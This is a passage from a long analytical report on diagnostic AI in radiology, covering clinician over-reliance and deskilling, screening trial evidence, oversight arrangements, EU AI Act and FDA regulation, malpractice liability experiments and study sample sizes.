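Experienced doctors can regain a skill they once had, but trainees who always work with AI might never acquire it. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, calls this failure to acquire skills "never-skilling". Trainees learn partly by struggling with difficult images, making mistakes and finding out why. Wu suggests that trainees interpret images alone before seeing the AI's answer, and that teachers show them cases where the AI was wrong. This is an opinion article, and Wu lists AI's effect on trainees' independence among the questions that still need research.

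The little evidence so far is fairly encouraging. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that endoscopists trained with AI later performed better on quality measures than those trained conventionally. But only six endoscopists took part, so differences in talent or teaching could explain the result.

In radiology, *Upskilling or deskilling* describes eight residents who scored disease severity on 150 chest X-rays. They made smaller errors and agreed with one another more when they had AI support. This shows that AI improved their work while they were using it. To show that they had learned from it, researchers would need to test them again without AI and compare them with residents who had never used it.

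### Why experiments find harm and trials find benefit

Radiologists in the wrong-advice experiments missed many cancers because of AI, while those in MASAI found more cancers with it. These results are compatible because the experiments measure the effect of wrong AI advice, and a trial measures the net effect of AI across all cases.

The AI's error rate makes a large difference to the total. In the eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues, the AI missed 35% of the cancers by design. At Johns Hopkins, it failed to mark 15 of the 171 cancers that doctors diagnosed (9%). Suppose that readers' sensitivity for cancers the AI misses always falls by 32 percentage points, as it did in the experiment:

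| For every 100 cancers | Eye-tracking experiment | Johns Hopkins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers the AI misses | 35 | 9 |
| Extra cancers that readers miss as a result | 11 | 3 |
| Gain in sensitivity needed on the other cancers to break even | 17 points | 3 points |

The same behaviour could therefore do serious harm in the experiment but very little in routine screening. The 9% is probably too low, because it leaves out cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed. But an unaided radiologist could not have seen many of those cancers either, so AI could not have made those readings worse.

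The mix of patients also affects how safe it is to rely on the AI's negative results. At Johns Hopkins, the AI classed 61.3% of examinations as low risk, and doctors diagnosed cancer in only 0.5 per 1,000 of those women, so a radiologist who reads those examinations a little less carefully will rarely miss a cancer. In the eye-tracking experiment, by contrast, most of the AI's negative results were wrong.

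A second reader can also catch a mistake before it reaches the patient. In the eye-tracking experiment, a typical reader found 39% of the AI's missed cancers with AI and 71% without it. If one reader of each kind read the same mammogram and their mistakes were independent, at least one would find the cancer 82% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.39) × (1 − 0.71) = 0.82

Two radiologists reading without AI would find a given cancer 92% of the time if their misses were independent. In practice, readers tend to struggle with the same cancers, so that figure is too high. In PRAIM, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer for 59% of the women in the AI group, so these women still had the protection of a reader working without it.

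Second readers can't explain MASAI's good result, however, because examinations the AI rated low or intermediate risk had only one reader, and false reassurance would do the most damage there. The interval cancer rate still stayed within the non-inferiority margin, which is fairly strong evidence that any harm from false reassurance was small compared with the benefits of the whole workflow.

Developers also tune the thresholds of screening products for routine use. PRAIM's software had one threshold for calling an examination normal and a much stricter one for showing an alert. Alerts appeared in 0.9% of examinations in the AI group, and only after the radiologist had given an answer. Their rarity gave radiologists less reason to ignore them, and their timing kept the AI's marks from influencing where radiologists first looked. By contrast, many experiments show advice on every case, including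 cases where the AI is unreliable.

Researchers could measure the harm more directly by running the AI on the mammograms from MASAI's control group and calculating what share of the low-scoring cancers two unaided radiologists had found. Comparing that with the share of low-scoring cancers that single radiologists found in the AI group would show how much detection the new workflow loses when the AI is wrong.

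## Human oversight and liability

In MASAI, most mammograms had only one reader, so that radiologist was usually the last check on the AI's risk score. Hospitals can also oversee AI in other ways, which catch different errors:

| Arrangement | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A clinician signs off every case | Wrong findings that the clinician can see and reject | Disease that the AI didn't mark and the clinician doesn't look for |
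| Two readers, with an arbitrator if they differ | One reader's mistake | Disease that both readers miss |
| Review of disagreements between AI and clinician | Cases where only one of them is wrong | Cases where both make the same mistake |
| Audit of a random sample | Common errors, including shared ones | Rare errors |
| Monitoring of performance over time | A change, such as more alerts after a software update | An error rate that has always been high |
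| Power to switch the AI off | Nothing by itself, but it limits the harm from a known fault | Any fault that nobody has noticed |

Reviewing only the cases where the clinician and the AI disagree saves a lot of work but can miss many errors. In the first round of the prostate experiment by Chen and colleagues, the radiologists' initial diagnosis was wrong in 221 readings. The AI disagreed in 109 of these, so a reviewer who saw only disagreements could have corrected about half. The clinician also has to answer before seeing the AI's output, because a clinician who adopts the AI's wrong answer no longer disagrees with it, and the case is not flagged for review.

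Random audits can find shared mistakes but will usually miss rare ones. In the earlier screening example, the AI cleared 9,449 women, six of whom had cancer. Auditing 5% of those results would mean rereading about 470 mammograms, with only a 26% chance of including any of the six. A hospital would probably learn more by reviewing the scan and AI output of every patient later found to have cancer.

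Hospitals can detect some problems with a diagnostic tool without knowing the correct diagnoses, by monitoring how often it flags images. If a tool that normally flags 5% of mammograms starts flagging 9% after the hospital buys a new scanner, somebody should investigate. But this monitoring won't reveal a type of tumour that the tool has missed since its first day, because a consistent error doesn't change the alert rate.

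Switching a tool off is safe only if staff can manage without it. In the lung nodule study, radiologists who had used AI for 26 months reported fewer nodules without it than they had before they started using it. A hospital that switches a tool off might need to arrange extra checks for a while.

### Why a signature is weak evidence of oversight

To correct an AI's mistake, a clinician needs time to look, evidence that doesn't come from the AI, the skill to interpret that evidence and the authority to act on it.

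The Singapore radiologists took a median of 12 seconds to report a normal X-ray with AI. That may be enough for an expert to confirm that an image is obviously normal, but it leaves little time to search for something the AI missed. Evidence independent of the AI could be the scan itself, an earlier scan or an opinion the clinician formed before seeing the AI's answer. A second radiologist who sees the same AI marks as the first is less independent than one who doesn't, because one wrong mark can mislead both.

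Competent oversight includes knowing how a particular tool fails as well as what the disease looks like. Clinicians can also have good evidence but lack the authority to act on it. The nurses in the Thai eye clinics, for example, could not clear a patient whose photograph the software had rejected.

A signature shows who accepted a report, but not how carefully they examined the image or whether they had doubts, as when a trainee doesn't dare contradict the software. Software logs are somewhat better evidence because they can show whether a radiologist opened last week's scan or changed a diagnosis after seeing the AI's, though they can't show how carefully the radiologist looked. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economics researcher Johannes Walter warns that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI.

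### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these conditions legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

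Making clinicians aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. Training in AI did not fully protect the Pakistani physicians from ChatGPT's errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act, by focusing on developers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a developer who warns radiologists about over-reliance still can't stop a hospital from giving them too many scans to read.

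Hospitals have their own duties as deployers, the organisations that use a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents. The article doesn't mention time or independent evidence, although "support" could arguably include both.

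Deployers must keep the system's logs for a period appropriate to its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for breast screening, where a missed cancer may not be discovered for two years or more. By then, a hospital that kept logs for only six months could have deleted the AI's output.

These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, which include the EU's medical device regulation. The 2028 date therefore applies to diagnostic AI that needs an outside body's assessment before sale as a medical device.

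Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities, which could include tools for public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private clinic might be able to keep using an unchanged product from 2027 without ever coming under these rules.

The oversight rules could also become narrower before they start. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a new provision that lets the Commission limit certain requirements where product law already gives equal or better protection. The provision covers the oversight requirements in Article 14 but not hospitals' duties under Article 26, and the Commission must specify the limits by 2 August 2027. The same law softened a duty that already applies. Hospitals and developers must take measures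 to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 that goes further. The proposal, which is not yet law, would move medical devices to another part of Annex I, where the Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. The Commission could still adopt specific rules for them later. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on the reform. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee supports removing duplicate requirements but wants health institutions to have rules on the human supervision of high-risk devices. TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies,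 responded that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent tests could create new risks for patients. Its members carry out such tests, so they have a commercial interest as well as relevant expertise.

AuntMinnieEurope's *Global societies issue statement on use of radiology AI* describes a joint statement from radiology societies in January 2024. A team led by Adrian Brady of the European Society of Radiology wrote the statement, which offers methods for monitoring whether AI tools remain stable and safe, and for judging whether they are suitable to work autonomously. It came out before the AI Act entered into force, so it can't settle how hospitals should apply the Act.

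### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

Clinicians may think more about being sued than about regulators. In an experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed on a CT scan that AI had correctly flagged. The patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had breached the duty of care if the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% if the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Penn State says jurors were almost 50% more likely to side against the radiologist who read once, but the increase is about 40% based on these figures.

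The radiologist dismissed a correct alert in both versions, so the jurors seem to have given credit for looking twice. It is less clear whether a second look protects patients, since reading order made little difference in the prostate and mammography experiments. A hospital could therefore reduce its legal risk this way without making diagnosis safer. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer and that each practice must weigh the cost against the lower liability.

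Bernstein's team had run a larger experiment the year before, with more than 1,300 participants. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports the results for another missed brain bleed:

| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
| --- | --- |
| There was no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants saw its false omission rate | About 33% |
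| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The false omission rate is the share of an AI's negative results that are wrong. Bernstein suggests that people assume AI is perfect and have more sympathy for radiologists once they learn that it makes errors. A low rate could also help the radiologist, because a juror may think it was reasonable to believe a negative result if the AI's negative results are nearly always right.

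When a radiologist has overridden an alert, the share of alerts that are wrong is the more relevant number. In the invented pneumothorax example, 98 of 116 alerts were false alarms. A juror who knew this might well understand why the radiologist dismissed one. Hospitals that measure how often their own alerts are wrong would have useful evidence for both court and training.

These experiments are probably better at showing which facts influence jurors than at predicting verdicts. Participants judged hypothetical cases, whereas real jurors hear competing expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other. Most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, although the likely verdict can affect the settlement.

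### How patients react to a disagreement

Patients may also pressure radiologists to accept an AI's findings. Madanay (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to imagine that their CT scan for lung cancer screening had shown a nodule. Depending on the version of the scenario, the radiologist recommended either another CT in six months or an immediate PET-CT, a more detailed scan.

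| Who recommended what | Agreement with radiologist (1–6) | Chose the radiologist's recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologist alone: wait | 4.57 | 63.0% |
| Radiologist and AI: wait | 4.55 | 63.3% |
| Radiologist: scan now; AI: wait | 4.63 | 64.5% |
| Radiologist: wait; AI: scan now | 4.01 | 47.9% |

Participants penalised the radiologist only for recommending less testing than the AI. In that case, they were also less willing to recommend the radiologist to family and friends. When the AI recommended an immediate scan and the radiologist advised against it, 52% of participants wanted the scan, compared with 37% when only the radiologist gave an opinion. If real patients behaved this way and could choose, the AI's advice would lead to about 15 extra immediate scans per 100 patients, even though the radiologist had considered it and rejected it.

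People who generally prefer more medical care reacted most strongly against the radiologist who recommended waiting. They made up 40% of the sample, while people who prefer less care made up 19%. Participants saw the AI's opinion beside the radiologist's but were not told why the two differed or how often the AI was wrong. A short explanation might reduce the effect, and Madanay recommends testing ways to communicate such disagreements.

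### Does liability push clinicians to defer?

Clinicians often expect to be blamed for decisions they make with AI. AuntMinnieEurope quotes Gleeson, a speaker at a European radiology congress, warning colleagues who act on an algorithm that "you will be responsible, not the company that developed it". Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about their legal position if they disagreed with the AI's assessment of a psychiatric patient. In the survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues, about a third of radiologists felt legally vulnerable when they overrode an AI tool that detects bleeding.

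The argument that this leads to over-reliance assumes that radiologists are more likely to be sued for overriding a correct alert than for accepting a false one. For example, an AI might flag 100 scans that a radiologist considers normal, two of which do show a bleed. Overriding every alert could lead to two lawsuits in which the AI was right. If the radiologist accepts them all instead, 98 patients have unnecessary tests, but few of them are likely to sue. A cautious radiologist might therefore follow alerts that they would reject on medical grounds, as two of the nine radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would.

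The same argument doesn't apply to negative results. Half of the mock jurors sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed, so agreeing with an AI that misses disease gives a radiologist little protection. Liability is therefore more likely to increase unnecessary tests than to cause missed cancers like those in the eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues.

Price and colleagues argued in 2019 that malpractice law favours standard care, so doctors would be afraid to follow AI advice that departs from it. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this with a story about a cancer patient. An AI recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7. Tacconelli,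 Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment and added German participants, including physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| What the doctor did | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German physicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
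| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepted advice to give a non-standard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give a non-standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Both teams conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. This is a good reply to Price and colleagues, but doctors who rejected standard advice got the lowest ratings in every group, which somewhat strengthens the worry about over-reliance.

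Those doctors had departed from standard care as well as from the AI, so it is fairer to compare doctors who gave the same kind of dose. In the US, following the AI raised the rating by 1.22 points in 2020 and by 0.42 in 2023, whether the dose was standard or non-standard. Following the AI still raised the rating in 2023, but only by about a third as much, although Tacconelli and colleagues describe the original findings as robust over time. The US public may have become less impressed by AI, or the two samples may have differed in other ways. Evidence from chemotherapy also applies only loosely to radiologists judging whether a shadow on an image is real.

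Tobia and colleagues also point out that legal risk depends on how likely harm is. A radiologist who is right to override an alert usually has nothing to defend in court, so legal pressure should matter most when the radiologist is unsure. Radiologists in PRAIM overrode more than half of the safety net's alerts, so any pressure to defer was far from overwhelming. The evidence fairly consistently suggests that people judge a doctor more harshly for rejecting correct AI advice. It doesn't show how much this changes radiologists' decisions, which would require comparing those decisions under different liability rules.

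### Should AI read some normal scans alone?

If clinicians add little by signing off results that the AI classifies as normal, hospitals could let the AI report those scans alone. Danish researchers have studied this for chest X-rays. In one study, software could identify 11.6% of outpatients' X-rays as normal, according to Radiology Today. A later study used X-rays from 1,961 patients at four hospitals, RSNA reports. The AI could clear 24.5% to 52.7% of unremarkable X-rays, according to HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray*.

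The threshold matters because an AI that clears more X-rays also misses more disease. Health Imaging's *AI rules out abnormal findings on chest X-rays, significantly reducing workloads* reports that the AI often had fewer critical misses than radiologists, and that its rate was just over 1% at a sensitivity of 95.4%. HCPLive mentions a higher rate of critical misses for the AI, so the AI's advantage evidently did not hold in every comparison.

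Supporters of autonomous AI want to start with narrow tasks. In AuntMinnie's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, Gefter argues that AI does well at recognising X-rays with no actionable disease, and at tuberculosis screening in places with many cases and few resources. He says autonomous AI is already used for such tasks. He favours selective referral, in which uncertain cases go to a radiologist.

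Some researchers want a radiologist to see every image. Radiology Business' *AI shows potential to reduce radiologists’ chest X-ray workload* describes research by Mansoor and colleagues on software that identifies X-rays with no actionable disease. They intended a radiologist to review every case eventually, using the AI's results to help put urgent cases first. They also warned that a wrong result could lead the radiologist to expect a normal X-ray. That risk is a reason for caution about the AI, but it also weakens the case for requiring a radiologist's sign-off, because a radiologist biased by the AI is less likely to catch its errors.

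The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much disease radiologists find in scans the AI has cleared. In PRAIM, a mammography study, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations that the AI had tagged as normal, or about one in 7,700. At the median of 16 seconds each, reading all these examinations once would take about 690 hours, or 34 hours per cancer. German screening uses two readers, so the actual time was longer. Supporters of autonomous reading can argue that radiologists would help more patients by spending that time on suspicious scans. Opponents can reply that the AI alone would have missed these 20 cancers, and that some of the women might have died as a result.

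Article 14 of the AI Act does not appear to rule out autonomous reading. It generally requires two people to confirm each match from a remote biometric identification system, but has no such rule for medical images. Under the article, oversight should fit the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it. If radiologists did not sign off on reports, a hospital would have to rely on audits, monitoring and the power to switch the AI off, which are poor at finding rare misses. The Danish researchers suggest a safer next step, in which the AI writes reports in routine practice but radiologists still review the X-rays. A hospital could then count the errors radiologists catch before deciding whether to end their review.

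## The evidence required before diagnostic use

If a hospital lets AI write chest X-ray reports while radiologists still review them, as the Danish researchers suggest, the AI can already affect patients. Developers and hospitals can answer many questions before reaching that point. The stages below are in roughly the order that exposes the fewest people to an untested tool:

| Stage | Question | A result that should stop or delay the tool |
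| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on data from other hospitals | Does the AI work on patients and scanners its developers didn't use? | Sensitivity drops sharply at one hospital |
| Silent trial | Does it work on every live case, including poor images? | It misses serious disease, or its results arrive too late |
| Usability test | Can users understand and correct the output? | Users misread a low risk as a high one |
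| Reader study with AI errors | Do readers improve overall, and what do they do when the AI is wrong? | Wrong advice costs more than right advice gains |
| Small supervised clinical use | Is it safe with real patients and workloads? | Staff work around it, or its errors reach patients |
| Randomised trial | Do patients or the service do better? | Interval cancers increase |
| Monitoring after release | Does it stay as good as it was? | Alerts or misses rise after an update |

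The first stage usually uses stored images, and nobody treats a patient using the AI's output until the fifth. *Can AI help rule out 'unremarkable' chest x-rays?*, in *AuntMinnie*, describes the Danish study of 1,961 patients in more detail. Two chest radiologists labelled 1,231 of the X-rays remarkable and 730 unremarkable, a category that included harmless abnormalities. A chest radiologist then graded each finding that the AI or the original report had missed as critical, clinically significant or insignificant, which keeps a missed old rib fracture from counting the same as a missed tumour.

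Two checklists set out what researchers should report at later stages. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, is for the first small studies in which clinicians use an AI on real patients. Its items include how often users agreed with the AI, why they departed from its advice and what errors occurred. CONSORT-AI, from 2020, is for randomised trials. Its items include the software version, how the researchers handled missing or poor-quality inputs, and how the AI's output contributed to decisions. Because both are reporting guidelines, a trial can satisfy every item and still be too small to detect harm.

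### A silent trial of 63,083 chest X-rays

The silent trial by Storey and colleagues shows how important it is to investigate an AI's apparent errors. For 12 months at five NHS hospital sites, they ran a commercial product, Annalise CXR Enterprise, on 63,083 adult chest X-rays and compared its findings with the radiologists' reports. The software classified 12,422 X-rays (20%) as normal.

The reports appeared to contradict about 750 of these normal results, or 6%. However, Storey and colleagues had used language software to label the reports, and they excluded 412 cases in which the label was wrong. Experts reviewed the remaining disagreements and found 31 clinically significant misses. The automatic comparison alone would have made the AI look far more dangerous than it was.

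Storey and colleagues reported significant misses in 0.05% of all the X-rays, or one in 2,000. But an AI that identifies normal X-rays can only miss disease in those it labels normal, so for a patient with a normal result, the rate was 31 in 12,422, or about one in 400.

Even one in 400 may be an underestimate. The experts reviewed only disagreements, so they would not have counted disease that both the AI and the radiologist missed. How much the misses matter also depends on how the product is used. If it only moves X-rays it classes as normal to the back of the queue, a miss delays a diagnosis, but if it reports those X-rays on its own, no radiologist sees them.

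The AI's abnormal results were much less informative. It flagged nearly two-thirds of the normal X-rays as abnormal, and only 57% of the X-rays it flagged were actually abnormal. Since about 47% of all the X-rays were abnormal, a flag gave a radiologist very little new information.

Most of the missed findings were subtle or overlapping lesions. The radiologists had found them without seeing the AI's answer, and the trial can't show whether they would still have found them after seeing the AI call the X-rays "normal". The 31 X-rays would be excellent material for a reader study because the mistakes came from an actual product, which avoids the main weakness of experiments with invented advice.

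### How many cancers a study needs

Suppose radiologists find 85% of cancers without AI, and researchers want to detect a fall to 80% with it. If separate groups of patients have their scans read with and without AI, the number of cancers needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two sensitivities. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that is only chance to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The result is

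7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.16) / 0.0025 ≈ 900

At 6 cancers per 1,000 women screened, a trial would need 150,000 women in each group to reach 900 cancers per group, or 300,000 women in total. The MASAI trial had about 106,000. Researchers would also have to wait for interval cancers to appear before they could calculate sensitivity.

A reader study needs fewer cancers because the same readers can interpret the same images with and without AI. The number then depends on how often the two readings differ:

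n ≈ 7.84 × (D − d²) / d²

Here d is the fall in sensitivity when readers use AI, and D is the share of cancers that they find only with AI or only without it. If readers find 10% of the cancers only without AI and 5% only with it, d is 0.05, D is 0.15, and the study needs about 460 cancers. Differences between readers would increase this number.

Both calculations cover all cancers, including those the AI finds. If the AI misses one cancer in ten, over-reliance on its negative results lowers overall sensitivity by five points only if it causes readers to miss half of those cancers. A study can therefore report no significant fall in overall sensitivity even when readers do much worse on the cancers the AI misses, where they most need to disagree with it.

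Testing readers directly on cancers the AI missed takes far fewer cases. In the eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues, sensitivity for these cancers fell by 32 points. If readers missed 40% of them that they would otherwise have found, and found 8% that they would otherwise have missed, the same formula gives a sample of about 29 cancers. Finding 29 real AI misses is the slow part, which is another reason to run a silent trial first.

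The same arithmetic limits what a hospital can learn after release. A hospital that screens 10,000 women a year sees about 60 cancers, so it would take 15 years to collect 900. A national registry would show a five-point fall much sooner. The American College of Radiology (2026) already runs one that compares how radiology AI performs across sites.

### Testing a model that uses more than the image

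A standard accuracy test gives a multi-input model complete and correct records. It therefore can't reveal the problem that Restrepo and colleagues found, in which leading models follow the text when it contradicts the X-ray. Developers need to alter the inputs deliberately. For the invented 74-year-old with pneumonia and "known heart failure" in her notes, the tests could look like this:

| Change to the case | What a safe assistant should do |
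| --- | --- |
| Remove the note | Report the patch and list the history as missing |
| Replace last week's scan with one from two years ago | Give the date of the comparison, and not write "unchanged since last week" |
| Insert another patient's note | Report the patch and flag the conflict |
| Run the same case ten times | Give the same diagnosis each time |

The last test is necessary because a generative model can give different answers to identical inputs. Two models could each be right 90% of the time, but one always fails on the same 10% of cases, while the other has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any case on each run. A single run per case would give them the same score. Over five runs, the first would be right every time on 90% of cases, and the second on only 59% (0.9⁵). Taking the most common of several answers would make the second model more accurate but would not change the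 first model's accuracy.

Open-ended output is harder to score, because two good radiologists might word the same report differently. Someone has to decide which differences count as errors and how serious they are. Language models could do some of this grading, but people would need to check a sample of the grades, because a model that overlooks missing findings would make an incomplete draft look safe.

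Updates can also make earlier evidence out of date. Many generative products depend on another company's model, which that company may change. Rerunning a fixed set of cases every night would reveal a large change in accuracy but not how clinicians respond to it. Suppose an update removes 20 false alarms and adds 20 missed nodules. The total number of errors stays the same, but radiologists who have learned to distrust the product's alerts and rely on its negative results are now more likely to miss nodules.

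### What imaging software has had to show in the US

US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. Among other conditions, the software must support a clinician's decision and let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendation. Software that analyses a medical image can't qualify, however good its explanations are. The FDA's January 2026 guidance sets out how the agency applies these conditions, but it can't remove the limit on images because that limit is in the statute.

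Regulating image and text differently could produce odd results, because a doctor could over-rely on either kind of model. A model that reads an X-ray with a patient's notes is a device, but one that suggests diagnoses from the notes and a radiologist's written description might not be regulated if it meets the other conditions.

Software that counts as a device usually goes through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. More than 96% of AI-enabled devices took this route, according to a hospital association's figure reported in the trade magazine 24x7. Radiology products must also meet requirements for their category, which include evidence that detection and diagnosis software improves readers' performance and that triage software triages effectively.

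The US requires some evidence on how clinicians perform with certain AI tools. But a manufacturer can meet the requirement by showing better average performance, such as a higher AUC, without showing how clinicians respond when the software is wrong. Manufacturers don't generally have to show that patients benefit.

In October 2025 the developer Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to let some companies skip 510(k) review for new detection, diagnosis and triage products. To qualify, a company would have needed an earlier clearance for a similar type of product, a monitoring plan, and a training program for sites using its software. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency reasoned that a clearance may not show that a manufacturer is proficient in the processes behind a device, even the one that was cleared. The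 agency was also concerned about variable performance, false results and the limitations of monitoring after release, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

### The FDA's ideas for generative devices

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither policy nor draft guidance, and it doesn't address whether the FDA has the legal power to do everything the paper describes. The agency has little experience with such products. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) mentions one cleared product, UpDoc, in which a language model handles the conversation but decisions follow a fixed protocol.

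The paper grades risk by how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be. The levels of independence are giving information, directing someone towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. According to Innolitics, the paper rates suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy as low risk but advising someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department as high risk, even though both are only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make advice less directive.

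By this logic, a draft radiology report that describes a nodule would probably be lower risk than one that also recommends a biopsy. On this scale, supervision by a clinician lowers the risk rating, but the reader experiments suggest that even experienced clinicians miss many of an AI's errors.

For testing before release, the FDA borrows from the way medicine trains and examines doctors. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes a model based on training, licensing, supervised practice and periodic reassessment. It has two main parts:

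- Benchmarking tests the finished product without patients. Innolitics lists ten areas, including recognising emergencies, expressing uncertainty, performing equally well for different groups and giving consistent answers over repeated runs.
- Clinical confirmation tests it in more realistic conditions. The options are real past cases, a silent trial, encounters with actors playing patients, clinicians' judgements of real cases, and a prospective study, which could be randomised. Not every product would need a prospective study.

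Manufacturers would have to test the product that clinicians use, not just the underlying model. When a case has no single right answer, they might compare the product's output with the consensus of a clinician panel or with what a median clinician would do. The paper does not specify sample sizes.

An examiner can assume that a trainee doctor who describes an X-ray correctly has looked at it, but can't assume the same of an AI model, because the text-only model in *MIRAGE* outscored radiologists without seeing any images. The FDA recognises related problems with public benchmarks, such as test questions that have leaked into a model's training data. A useful radiology benchmark would also need to swap or remove images to check that the model uses them.

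The most consequential idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers could repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real output, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such products cleared and so has an interest in the outcome, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before release tests one version in one population, whereas monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. The agency had also cited the limits of monitoring when it rejected Harrison.ai's petition four months earlier.

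All three monitoring methods mainly examine the AI's output and don't necessarily measure what clinicians do with it. A manufacturer could therefore use all three without noticing that radiologists had stopped looking for nodules the software didn't mark. Monitoring could show how clinicians use the output only if hospitals also recorded the changes clinicians made to it and patients' later diagnoses.

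### Responses to the consultation

The comment period closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with widely varied advice. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) says they came from patients, healthcare providers and companies.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two scales but wants objective criteria and worked examples, because companies might otherwise classify similar products differently. It also warns that sharp boundaries could lead companies to design products to avoid a category instead of reducing risk. It would replace broad claims of "competency" with tests of specific tasks, and asks the FDA to explain when a silent trial would be enough.

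The objection to competency is sound in radiology, where a model's accuracy can vary widely between findings. But testing tasks separately can miss failures that appear only when the tasks are combined. For example, a model may be able to read both an X-ray and a note but follow the wrong one when they conflict.

An earlier FDA consultation, on monitoring AI devices in use, also divided respondents. According to Healthcare Dive, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies opposed new requirements. Formal rules for generative devices may be far off. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that key guidance came years after the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices. The law firm adds that the FDA's new paper doesn't specify how much evidence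 each level of risk would require.

Congress may separately let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis, under draft legislation described in ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026). This could bring better versions to patients sooner, but faster review of each version leaves less time to test how clinicians use it.

### Practice in the EU, the UK and South Korea

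In the EU, an outside body reviews the clinical evidence for most diagnostic AI before it goes on sale. The medical device regulation requires manufacturers to evaluate clinical performance, but it does not specifically require detection software to improve readers' results. Great Britain accepts products with the EU's CE mark, so manufacturers can often use the same evidence in both markets. South Korea, which has approved a drafting product, published review guidelines for generative AI devices in January 2025.

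These differences affect what companies sell. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports Harrison.ai's argument that manufacturers often offer narrower products in the US because clearance there is burdensome. The maker of the Singapore chest X-ray software sells a narrower product in the US. The wider product could help more patients or produce more errors, so the difference doesn't show which regulator is right.

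### Should approval depend on how clinicians perform with the AI?

The best argument for requiring results from clinicians using the AI is that the AI's own accuracy doesn't reliably predict those results. The model tested by Agarwal and colleagues was more accurate than most radiologists, so a regulator that looked only at the model would have expected a large benefit, but using it did not make radiologists more accurate on average.

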